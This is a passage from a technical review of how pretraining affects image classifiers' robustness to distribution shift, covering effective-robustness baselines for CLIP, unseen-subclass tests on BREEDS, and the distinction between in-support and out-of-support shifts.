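The baseline for ImageNet models predicts target accuracy from accuracy on the kind of data they trained on. CLIP trained on captioned web images instead. A low ImageNet score could mean that CLIP is a weak classifier, or just that ImageNet's photographs and labels differ from what it learned. In the second case, the baseline would predict too low a target accuracy, and CLIP would seem more robust than it is.

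Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this choice can reverse a comparison. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the target. The YFCC models looked more robust when source accuracy was measured on ImageNet, since they were mostly above the ImageNet models' line, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when it was measured on held-out YFCC images.

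They therefore predicted target accuracy from both source accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b).

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two source test sets, expit is the inverse of the logit, and w₁, w₂ and b come from a linear regression. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Fitting it required models with many combinations of the two accuracies, so the researchers also trained on mixtures of the datasets. YFCC and LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images, have no class labels, so the researchers created test labels by searching the tags or captions for ImageNet class names, keeping an image only if it matched exactly one class.

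For ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone was a poor predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-R, with an R² of 0.22. Adding LAION accuracy raised this to 0.98. A second predictor can never lower R² on the models used for the fit, but an increase this large shows that LAION accuracy carried information that ImageNet accuracy lacked. Average effective robustness over four target sets changed as follows:

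| Models | One source test set (points) | Two source test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| CLIP models trained on 15 million YFCC pairs | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs | +22.59 | +1.30 |

The ImageNet models are below zero in the first column because the researchers fitted one line to all the models together. The last row is the strongest test, since the downloaded models were not used to fit either baseline. About 94% of their average advantage disappeared. On ImageNet-R, 7.5 points of a 39.8-point advantage remained, while on sketches an advantage of 38.9 points became a deficit of 1.3.

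The plane also offers another explanation for Miller and colleagues' finding that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CIFAR-10 models on new versions of CIFAR-10. In Shi and colleagues' data, ImageNet models had an advantage of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when the baseline used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.6 points when it also used ImageNet accuracy.

### The dispute over the baseline

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) had already defended the simpler comparison in *Quality Not Quantity*. They agree that it is unclear which data are familiar to a model trained on a broad web collection, so they use ImageNet only as a reference point. In their view, an ideal model would be equally accurate on ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same objects, whatever its training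 data, and effective robustness measures progress towards that ideal.

The two positions can be reconciled. Changing the baseline does not change which sketches CLIP labels correctly, so a user who wants one classifier for photographs and drawings benefits from its accuracy regardless of the source. The plane shows that CLIP's accuracy on drawings is about what one would expect from a model that does this well on both ImageNet and web images. If those web images include drawings, the second source test already contains part of the shift, and the plane subtracts the benefit of having trained on drawings. An effective robustness of zero therefore doesn't mean that broad pretraining was useless.

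The evidence from the plane also has limits. The method requires held-out data from each model's training collection, so Shi and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose training data is private. It also assumes that the two source test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the target. Shi and colleagues trained their own models on only 15 million pairs, far fewer than the original CLIP used.

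Researchers also disagree about how familiar CLIP's test images were. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap raised accuracy on any one set by an estimated 0.6 points at most. But a search for copies would not count two different pencil drawings of a dog as overlap. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that, on sketches and other renditions, CLIP models trained only on natural photographs had effective robustness much closer to that of ImageNet models. However, *Feature contamination* (2024) cites experiments in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that resembled the test sets, and CLIP still kept a large part of its robustness.

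CLIP's training data contained almost no images resembling handwritten digits, so these digits are a simple test of how it handles unfamiliar data. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88.4% of them correctly, while a logistic regression trained on the raw pixels reached 92.5%. The regression had the advantage of labelled digits, but the task is easy enough that Radford and colleagues took the result as evidence that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation.

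### Comparison with the raw gap and the ratio

Many papers report only the raw gap between source and target accuracy, or the ratio of target to source accuracy. The table applies each measure to three models, using the invented line from the start of this section. Models A and B are a hypothetical pair from Taori and colleagues, and Model C is an ordinary model on the line.

| Measure | Question | Model A: 80% source, 75% target | Model B: 90% source, 76% target | Model C: 95% source, 86% target |
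|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | How often is the model right on the shifted data? | 75% | 76% | 86% |
| Raw gap | How many points of accuracy does the shift cost? | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Ratio | What share of its source accuracy does the model keep? | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Effective robustness | Does the model do better on the shifted data than baseline models with the same source accuracy? | +11.0 | −1.4 | 0.0 |

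A developer who expects only shifted data should choose Model C, although it has no effective robustness and Model A has a smaller gap. A researcher looking for a training method that changes how models generalise should study Model A.

The raw gap shows how far a test score on familiar data will overstate accuracy in use, but it can grow even when a model improves on both familiar and shifted data. In *PERL* (2026), adapting a CLIP model to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 70.3% and its average accuracy on four shifted sets from 57.2% to 60.0%. The gap grew from 9.6 to 10.3 points, and the ratio of shifted to ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.7% to 85.3%. Both measures make the adaptation look harmful, even though it raised average accuracy on the shifted sets.

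The ratio can improve even when the gap widens, because it accounts for a model with higher source accuracy having more accuracy to lose. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a yellow eggplant. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.0% on the standard images to 51.3% on the colour variants. Label descriptions that mentioned visual attributes raised these accuracies to 85.6% and 55.1%. The gap widened from 29.8 to 30.5 points, but the ratio rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Without a baseline, neither number shows whether the new descriptions helped more with unusual colours than the higher source accuracy would predict.

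The ratio also isn't adjusted for chance accuracy. With two equally common labels, a model with 90% source accuracy that does no better than chance on the target still keeps 56% of its accuracy. With 17 labels, it would keep less than 7%, so ratios from tasks with different numbers of labels are hard to compare.

For unseen subclasses, a suitable baseline is a set of models trained from scratch on the source subclasses. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses this kind of baseline for other shifts, after checking that the from-scratch models fall on a line when accuracy under the shift is plotted against source accuracy. Effective robustness measures how much more accurate a pretrained model is on the unseen subclasses than a from-scratch model with the same source accuracy. That advantage includes anything the model learned about those subclasses during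 pretraining.

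## Direct tests on unseen subclasses

BREEDS has the from-scratch baseline that this comparison needs, and in 2022 Kumar and colleagues tested pretrained models on two of its tasks. They trained linear probes on the source photographs and used target images only for evaluation. They tested three pretrained networks: a CLIP ResNet-50, a CLIP ViT-B/16 (a larger vision transformer), and MoCo-v2, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels or captions. MoCo-v2's training makes the vectors of two randomly altered copies of one photograph more similar and the vectors of different photographs less similar.

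The table compares these linear probes with the from-scratch networks of Santurkar and colleagues. The probit distance is the source probit minus the target probit. The last column is the error rate on unseen subclasses divided by the error rate on seen ones.

| Task | Model | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Subclass gap (points) | Probit distance | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
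| Living-17 | ResNet-50 from scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 1.23 | 5.5 |
| Living-17 | Probe on MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 14.3 | 0.89 | 5.1 |
| Living-17 | Probe on CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 | 78.6 | 16.1 | 0.82 | 4.0 |
| Living-17 | Probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.5 | 87.6 | 9.9 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-50 from scratch | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 1.21 | 4.6 |
| Entity-30 | Probe on MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 63.2 | 27.4 | 0.98 | 3.9 |

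Kumar and colleagues give two source accuracies for the from-scratch network on Living-17: 92.4% in their table, which matches BREEDS, and 89.3% in their text. The lower figure is probably the Entity-30 result copied by mistake, because the same passage gives the training length as 300 passes through the data. That is the Entity-30 setting, while the Living-17 networks trained for 450. With the lower figure, the Living-17 gap would be 31.1 points instead of 34.2.

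### How much of the gap closes

Every pretrained model in the table is much more accurate on unseen subclasses than the from-scratch network. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the subclass gap on Living-17 falls from 34.2 points to 9.9, a 71% reduction, but the probit distance falls by only about a third, from 1.23 to 0.80.

Pretraining hardly changes the ratio of errors on unseen subclasses to errors on seen ones. Out of 1,000 images from each group, the from-scratch network mislabels 76 from seen subclasses and 418 from unseen ones, while the CLIP probe mislabels 25 and 124. Pretraining removed about two-thirds of the errors on seen subclasses and a slightly larger share of those on unseen ones, so there are still about five times as many errors on unseen subclasses.

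For someone sorting animal photographs, the fall from 418 errors to 124 matters most. But a developer who measured a 2.5% error rate only on familiar breeds would still badly underestimate the error rate on new ones.

Higher source accuracy alone would predict some of the improvement. If the probit distance had stayed at 1.23, a model with 97.5% source accuracy would have scored about 77% on the target, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 10.7 points more. The five networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch give a stricter baseline. A line fitted to their Living-17 results on the probit scale, with a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of −1.00, predicts about 82%, which leaves roughly 6 points of effective robustness. Both predictions are extrapolations, since the five networks had source accuracies of only 80% to 90%, but both indicate that pretraining raised target accuracy by more than the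 higher source accuracy would predict.

The ranking of the two ResNet-50 probes depends on the measure. MoCo-v2 has higher target accuracy and a smaller accuracy gap, but CLIP has a smaller probit distance and a lower error ratio. MoCo-v2's advantage on unseen animals therefore seems to come from being better at Living-17 in general.

These figures also depend on how the developer adapts the model. For example, full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 gave a target accuracy of 81.5%, about six points below the probe.

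### Why two subclasses can be enough

A probe for Living-17 learns the label "bear" from only sloth bears and American black bears. Kumar and colleagues analyse a simple linear case that shows how this could work for polar bears too. Suppose the correct output for an input x is

y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x,

where B⋆ extracts k useful features and v⋆ holds the weights that turn those features into an answer. If the pretrained network already computes B⋆x, the probe only has to find v⋆. It can do this exactly if the source data vary along all k feature directions, because then only one set of weights fits the data. The probe is then correct on every input, including inputs unlike anything in the source data.

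The argument holds only if the pretrained features describe the unseen subclasses well and the source subclasses differ from one another in enough ways to determine the weights. If every training bear were black, the source data could not show whether colour matters. The best probe's 12.4% error rate suggests that real features and source data only partly meet these conditions.

On Entity-30, the MoCo-v2 probe removed only a quarter of the errors on unseen subclasses, compared with 57% on Living-17. Entity-30's labels are broader and sometimes odd. The "fruit" training images show strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the target images include acorns and buckeyes. The "footwear" training images include maillots, which are swimsuits. Even perfect visual features would not be enough for a probe to group acorns with strawberries, because that grouping depends on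 how people use the word "fruit".

The human annotators in BREEDS had little trouble with Entity-30's unseen subclasses, so odd labels probably explain only some of the errors. Tuning also contributes. Kumar and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, by accuracy on source images. Choosing it by accuracy on target images instead raised target accuracy from 63.2% to 69.2% on Entity-30, but only from 82.2% to 82.4% on Living-17. The features could therefore support a better Entity-30 classifier than the one chosen using source images.

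On Entity-30, even that better probe falls well short of the 77.6% that Santurkar and colleagues' from-scratch ResNet-50 reached after they retrained its last layer on labelled target images. On Living-17, the same procedure gave 86.0%, which the CLIP ViT-B/16 probe exceeded without any target labels.

### Leakage from the pretraining data

MoCo-v2's pretraining data overlapped heavily with the target subclasses. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs per class, so the network had probably processed more than a thousand photographs of polar bears. BREEDS takes its test photographs from ImageNet's separate validation set, so the overlap probably involves the subclasses and not the exact test images.

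Kumar and colleagues point out that this pretraining used no target labels. MoCo-v2 could learn from the photographs that polar bears look more like black bears than like crabs, but not that both are called "bear". Its 82.2% accuracy therefore shows that a label learned from two subclasses can extend to others if the network already has good features for them. It doesn't show how well the network would represent a species missing from pretraining.

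CLIP's captions could supply even the superclass label, since "polar bear" contains the word "bear" and a caption for a papillon may well mention that it is a dog. A probe would need only a little labelled data to use this information. Outside researchers can't count such captions because the training data is private.

The match between pretraining and test data may matter. Of the two ResNet-50s, MoCo-v2 had the higher target accuracy, even though it trained on only about 1.3 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's total. Its images came from the same dataset as the test, which may have helped, but the two training methods also differ. A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain MoCo-v2 again without the 34 target subclasses and repeat the probe. The drop in target accuracy would measure how much the leaked images had contributed.

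### A test on subclasses missing from pretraining

Su and colleagues tested pretraining on data that excludes the unseen subclasses. Their largest task has 25 broad labels, with 383 training subclasses from the standard thousand-class ImageNet and 3,872 unseen subclasses found only in the larger ImageNet collection. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on the standard ImageNet. Pretraining reduced the accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses only from 30.3 points to 28.0.

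MoCo-v2 also trained on the standard ImageNet, yet with it the Living-17 gap fell by almost 20 points. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because pretraining also added much less data in Su and colleagues' test. Their from-scratch network had already trained on about 489,000 images, over a third of the pretraining set. The from-scratch networks for Living-17 had only about 40,000 images, so pretraining on ImageNet multiplied their data roughly thirtyfold. The small improvement in the leak-free test is a reason to read the BREEDS results cautiously, but it doesn't show how pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images would affect accuracy on a subclass that appears in none of them.

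Pretraining made unseen subclasses easier to detect, even though it barely reduced the accuracy gap. Su and colleagues scored each image by how far its features lay from those of the training labels. For the from-scratch network, this score was no better than chance at separating unseen subclasses from seen ones, with an AUC of 0.45. With pretraining, the AUC rose to 0.75. Average confidence was 11.2 points lower on unseen subclasses than on seen ones without pretraining, and 14.5 points lower with it.

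Freezing a network and retraining its last layer doesn't seem to narrow the gap by itself. Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the fine-grained names of the seen subclasses, froze them, and then trained a new final layer on the broad labels. The gap for ResNet-50 on Living-17 was 31.6 points, compared with 32.4 after ordinary training. The improvement in Kumar and colleagues' probes must therefore come mainly from the pretrained features.

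### Narrowing the gap without pretraining

More varied labelled data can also narrow the gap. In Su and colleagues' 25-label task, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch had 117 dog breeds in its training data, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% on those breeds to 96.0% on new ones. For bears, which had two training subclasses, it fell from 88.3% to 19.3%. Dogs and bears differ in other ways, so the researchers varied the number of training subclasses while keeping the number of images per label fixed. Going from one subclass per label to four raised accuracy on unseen subclasses from 26.1% to 45.8%. Accuracy on seen subclasses rose less, from 79.8% to 85.8%, and the probit distance between the two shrank from 1.47 to 1.18.

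Generative classifiers may also help. They learn what the images for each label look like and choose the label that best accounts for a new image, while an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given an image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trained generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30 using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. At the same source accuracy, they had higher target accuracy than the ordinary networks in BREEDS. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30, where the MoCo-v2 probe had helped less than on Living-17. Since these models had no pretraining, leaked subclasses can't explain their effective robustness.

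### Plex and much larger pretraining

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger pretraining on a related problem. The vision version of Plex is a transformer with up to 325 million parameters, pretrained on up to 4 billion images from Google's JFT collection. Two additions are meant to make its predictions more reliable. BatchEnsemble approximates averaging several networks with less computation, and a modified last layer allows for some images having noisier labels than others.

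The researchers fine-tuned Plex on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Yuan and colleagues had earlier divided into groups of semantically similar images. These groups are looser subclasses than named breeds. The researchers held out 30 groups from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on each. The main comparison used the 25th-percentile accuracy, which a quarter of the unseen groups fell below. Plex did far better on this measure than Yuan and colleagues' networks, which had no large-scale pretraining.

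To find out which ingredients mattered, Tran and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version | Effect on accuracy for unseen groups |
|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble throughout, ordinary last layer | Slightly lower than full Plex, mainly on CIFAR-100 |
| BatchEnsemble only during fine-tuning | Slightly lower again |
| Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning | Clearly lower than full Plex, but the difference is much smaller than Plex's lead over the networks without large-scale pretraining |

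They concluded that pretraining was an important cause of the improvement. This is plausible, but every version in the table had large-scale pretraining. Without results for the same transformer trained from scratch, we can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of other differences between Plex and the earlier networks. JFT is also large enough that it very probably contains pictures resembling those in the unseen groups, so Plex has the same leakage problem as CLIP.

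### Newer image encoders

The CLIP models in these tests date from 2021. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published BREEDS scores for newer encoders such as Meta's DINOv3 or Google's SigLIP 2. Recent papers use similar models and datasets but don't test unseen subclasses. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) groups ImageNet classes by the BREEDS method and includes a CLIP-based model, but that model was trained on all thousand classes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fits linear probes to DINOv3 and tests them on digitally corrupted images of familiar categories.

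*DINOv3* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It reports that a linear probe on the model's features identified species in iNaturalist 2021, a set of wildlife photographs, with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the best rival trained on images and text. However, the probe was trained on labelled photographs of the same species it had to identify, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on unseen species. Features that separate thousands of species might well help with an unfamiliar one, but this experiment didn't test that.

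Su and colleagues' version of iNaturalist, which holds out half of its species, could provide the missing test. The best network they trained from scratch scored 79.5% on the training species and 69.6% on the held-out ones. They have released their data and code, so others could run DINOv3 on the same split. To learn how DINOv3 handles species it has never seen, those testers would also need to know which held-out species appeared in its pretraining images.

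## Why pretraining helps with new inputs but not with biased data

How much pretraining helps depends heavily on the distribution shift. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry compared 55 models that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet with a baseline fitted to 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

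The researchers propose, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the task's labelled data but doesn't correct biases in that data.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is in-support if every target input could reasonably have come from the source. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and these proportions reverse when people use the classifier. This shift is in-support because the training data already included outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a classifier that relies on the setting will now do badly.

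A shift is out-of-support if some target inputs could not reasonably have come from the source distribution. For example, a classifier trained only on daytime photographs might be given night-time ones. The labelled data doesn't determine how the classifier should respond to these inputs, so what it learned in pretraining can make a difference.

### The theorem

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx. Training adjusts the weights w to minimise

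L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)),

summed over the source data. The theorem has two conditions. The source inputs must all lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, which means that the data lacks variation in some direction. The loss must also have a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would then always lower the loss further. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from initial weights w_init converges to

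ŵ = w\* + proj_W⊥(w_init).

The first part, w\*, lies in W and depends only on the source data. The second part is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to W, which training does not change.

Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input x, so every update stays inside W and doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Within W the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. The perpendicular part adds nothing to ŵᵀx when x is inside W, so a pretrained classifier and one trained from scratch make the same predictions there and can differ only on inputs outside W.

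An invented example with two features shows both cases. Let x₁ be 1 outdoors and −1 indoors, and let x₂ be 1 for an animal with a Dalmatian's spots and 0 otherwise. The label is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The training data has equal numbers of cats and dogs, split between indoors and outdoors as above. It contains no Dalmatians, so every training input has x₂ = 0 and W is the x₁ axis.

The from-scratch classifier starts with weights (0, 0). The pretrained one starts with (0, 3), so it ignores the setting and treats spots as a sign of a dog. Training moves the first weight of both to ln 9, or about 2.2, because this gives an outdoor animal a 90% probability of being a dog. The gradient for the second weight is a multiple of x₂, which is always zero in the training data, so that weight stays at 0 in the from-scratch classifier and 3 in the pretrained one.

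| Photograph | Input (x₁, x₂) | Score from scratch | Score with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor poodle | (1, 0) | 2.2 (dog) | 2.2 (dog) |
| Indoor poodle | (−1, 0) | −2.2 (cat) | −2.2 (cat) |
| Indoor Dalmatian | (−1, 1) | −2.2 (cat) | 0.8 (dog) |

Pretraining fixes the error on the indoor Dalmatian but not the one on the indoor poodle. The setting initially had no effect on the pretrained classifier's output, but training on biased data made the output depend on it. Pretraining can also introduce errors. If the second weight had started at −3, an outdoor Dalmatian would score −0.8 and be classified as a cat, although the from-scratch classifier gets it right.

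Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Many different networks can fit the same source data, and pretraining could in principle steer training towards one that relies less on a bias. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the rule holds for networks.

### Artificial shifts

The researchers altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each type. As a baseline, they trained a vision transformer from scratch and tested it at successive points in training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, CLIP and AugReg.

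| Shift | Source images | Target images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label frequency | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 classes supply 80% | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
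| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Starting full fine-tuning from a trained linear probe or from CLIP's zero-shot classifier did not help with the in-support shifts either. CLIP did show substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint when fine-tuning started from the zero-shot classifier and used a low learning rate or few training steps. This agrees with the theorem, which assumes that training runs until the weights settle. But these settings generally lowered both source and target accuracy, so a developer would have little reason to choose them.

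Changing the strength of the biases made little difference, except when 90% of the source images had their class's tint and the rest had a random tint. Pretrained models then showed some effective robustness, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped them extrapolate from the few randomly tinted images. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is therefore gradual.

### Dividing natural test sets

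Natural shifts usually mix the two types. For example, most drawings look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but a few are almost photographic. The researchers therefore split three natural test sets by estimating how likely each image was under the source distribution compared with the target.

They combined each test set with 100,000 ImageNet images and fine-tuned a CLIP model to tell the two apart. Bayes' theorem turns its output into the ratio they needed:

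p_source(x) / p_target(x) = P(source | x) / P(target | x) × P(target) / P(source).

The last factor comes from the proportions in the combined set. An image counted as in-support if the ratio was at least 0.2, meaning the target was at most five times as likely as the source to produce it, and as out-of-support otherwise. The researchers scored each image with a classifier that hadn't been trained on it, and rescaled the classifiers' confidence to match how often they were right.

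| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness in-support | Effective robustness out-of-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Small | Small |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small | Large |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small | Large |

Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To control for this, the researchers reweighted the out-of-support images to match the in-support images in difficulty, measured by the share of models trained from scratch that misclassified each image. Pretraining's advantage on sketches and renditions shrank but remained substantial.

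The in-support result for sketches depends on only 162 images. With so few images, a single model's accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points. Averaging over 55 models doesn't remove this uncertainty because all of them were tested on the same images.

The method put 81% of ImageNetV2's images in the out-of-support group, although the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. A classifier trained to separate two datasets can use any difference between them, even one irrelevant to recognising the object. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls on ImageNetV2 because its examples are harder, not because they are unfamiliar, which would explain why pretraining helps so little. If so, pretraining may or may not help with images labelled out-of-support.

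### Correcting the bias separately

If unfamiliar inputs and biased data cause different errors, remedies for the two problems should correct errors on different images. The researchers tested this on FMoW, a satellite image dataset. Its target images come from later years, and models do poorly on regions with few training images. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 to help with the later years and used Deep Feature Reweighting to help with the underrepresented regions. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only a network's final layer, using data that gives each group equal total weight.

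Each remedy raised worst-region accuracy above the line for networks trained from scratch, and the combination raised it most. The two remedies corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. However, the researchers retrained the final layer on the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation images, so some of the benefit of retraining may have come from new kinds of image and not from the balancing. CLIP's gain also differs from Miller and colleagues' earlier result, in which ImageNet-pretrained networks stayed on the line for these satellite images. The difference in pretraining data may explain this, but the two studies also used different networks and training procedures.

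Deep Feature Reweighting can work only if the frozen features already contain enough information to classify the neglected groups. A final layer trained on biased data may fail to use that information. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* therefore trains the final layer on shifted data, so that a biased layer doesn't make the pretrained features look worse than they are.

A second experiment changed the fine-tuning data instead. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can learn to predict hair colour from gender. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

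The researchers then built a much smaller dataset of 64 images, half of them real photographs of women and half edited copies with the opposite hair colour. They used an image-editing model and kept only its changes to the hair, so that age, hairstyle and other attributes were the same for both labels. After fine-tuning on these 64 images, the same CLIP model had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and was more robust than after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Networks trained from scratch on edited data were also robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

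The small dataset contained no men, so the model had to extrapolate to them. The pretrained model did this better than predicted by a line fitted to the results of networks trained from scratch. A simpler set of 64 women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well than the edited pairs. A developer with only 64 labelled images might not match these results, because the researchers chose their training settings by averaging over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

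### What the rule implies for subclasses

Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a shift as out-of-support when it introduces subpopulations absent from the source data, as in BREEDS, though they did not test unseen subclasses. A shift that only changes how frequent each group is is typically in-support. Their rule would imply that pretraining can help with a Dalmatian missing from the labelled data, but not with a waterbird that a model mislabels because it is standing on land. The paper's experiments don't establish this.

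The evidence on unseen subclasses partly supports it. The best CLIP probe on Living-17 was more accurate on unseen animals than expected from its source accuracy, but pretraining barely narrowed the gap when Su and colleagues excluded the unseen subclasses from the pretraining data. The theorem is consistent with both results. The initial weights can matter for inputs outside W, but they help only if pretraining taught the model something useful about the new direction.

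The theorem also doesn't apply well to new combinations of familiar features. Suppose the training animals include spotted ones with upright ears and plain ones with floppy ears. A spotted dog with floppy ears is out-of-support because no training animal has both features. But the training data still spans the whole plane, since it varies in both features, so pretraining would make no difference in the linear case. Many unseen breeds probably combine familiar features in new ways, so the support for pretraining helping with them comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

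Rare subclasses can fall between new inputs and biased data. A subclass with five labelled images is formally in-support because it appears in the training data, but a pretrained model may generalise better from those five images than a model without pretraining. Similarly, Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that pretraining improved language models' performance where a spurious correlation broke down, because the models generalised better from the few counterexamples in their training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as a limited form of extrapolation that leaves the underlying bias in place.

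### When the pretraining data is biased too

The perpendicular weights that remain after training can also carry a bias from the pretraining data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) make this argument for a linear classifier and test it in networks in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. They pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog photographs, pretrained networks on the result, and adapted them to other tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding the square to test images caused more errors in these networks than in networks pretrained without the squares. The effect appeared in both frozen and fully fine-tuned networks, but it was weaker after full fine-tuning.

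The researchers next added the square at random to the new task's training images, so that it no longer predicted any label. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. We would expect this if training can correct a model only along directions in which the new data varies, and only through the weights it is allowed to change.

Ordinary ImageNet pretraining had similar effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to pictures of tennis balls, an ImageNet class that CIFAR-10 lacks, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone were not. If tennis balls started to appear in the target images, pretraining would make a classifier less robust.

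The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify gender and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 CelebA images for each of 11 attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men. The gender network was more biased than all the others on four of the 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes. Its extra bias disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Small changes to the balance of the fine-tuning data also removed much of the bias, usually with little loss of performance.

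### Later tests of the rule

One large study seems to contradict the rule. For *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) created spurious correlations, rare attributes and unseen attributes in five image datasets. ImageNet pretraining raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy across these shifts from 62.4% to 81.5%. They report gains for every kind of shift, including spurious correlations.

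But these are raw accuracies, not effective robustness. The training sets were also tiny (49 to 1,600 images), and only 1% of the images in the spurious-correlation tests broke the correlation, so those tests were close to out-of-support, like the 90% tint. A comparison with zero-shot models such as CLIP fits the rule better. With pretraining, most of the methods that Jeon and colleagues tested beat these models on rare and unseen attributes but did worse than them when the shift included a spurious correlation. The zero-shot models had never trained on the biased task data, though some were also much larger.

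Recent work on language models describes the same weakness. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning updates can't separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with weak and strong spurious correlations and found that the strong ones often, but not always, lowered performance. These results show that pretrained models still acquire biases from later training, but not how much pretraining reduces the problem, because there were no models trained from scratch for comparison.

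A zero-shot classifier avoids biases in the task's labelled data, but not those from pretraining. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 zero-shot models on pictures of cars pasted onto urban or country scenes with a misleading object, such as a cow or a traffic light. Models pretrained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for models pretrained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These models also differ in design, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

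## Which properties of the pretraining data matter

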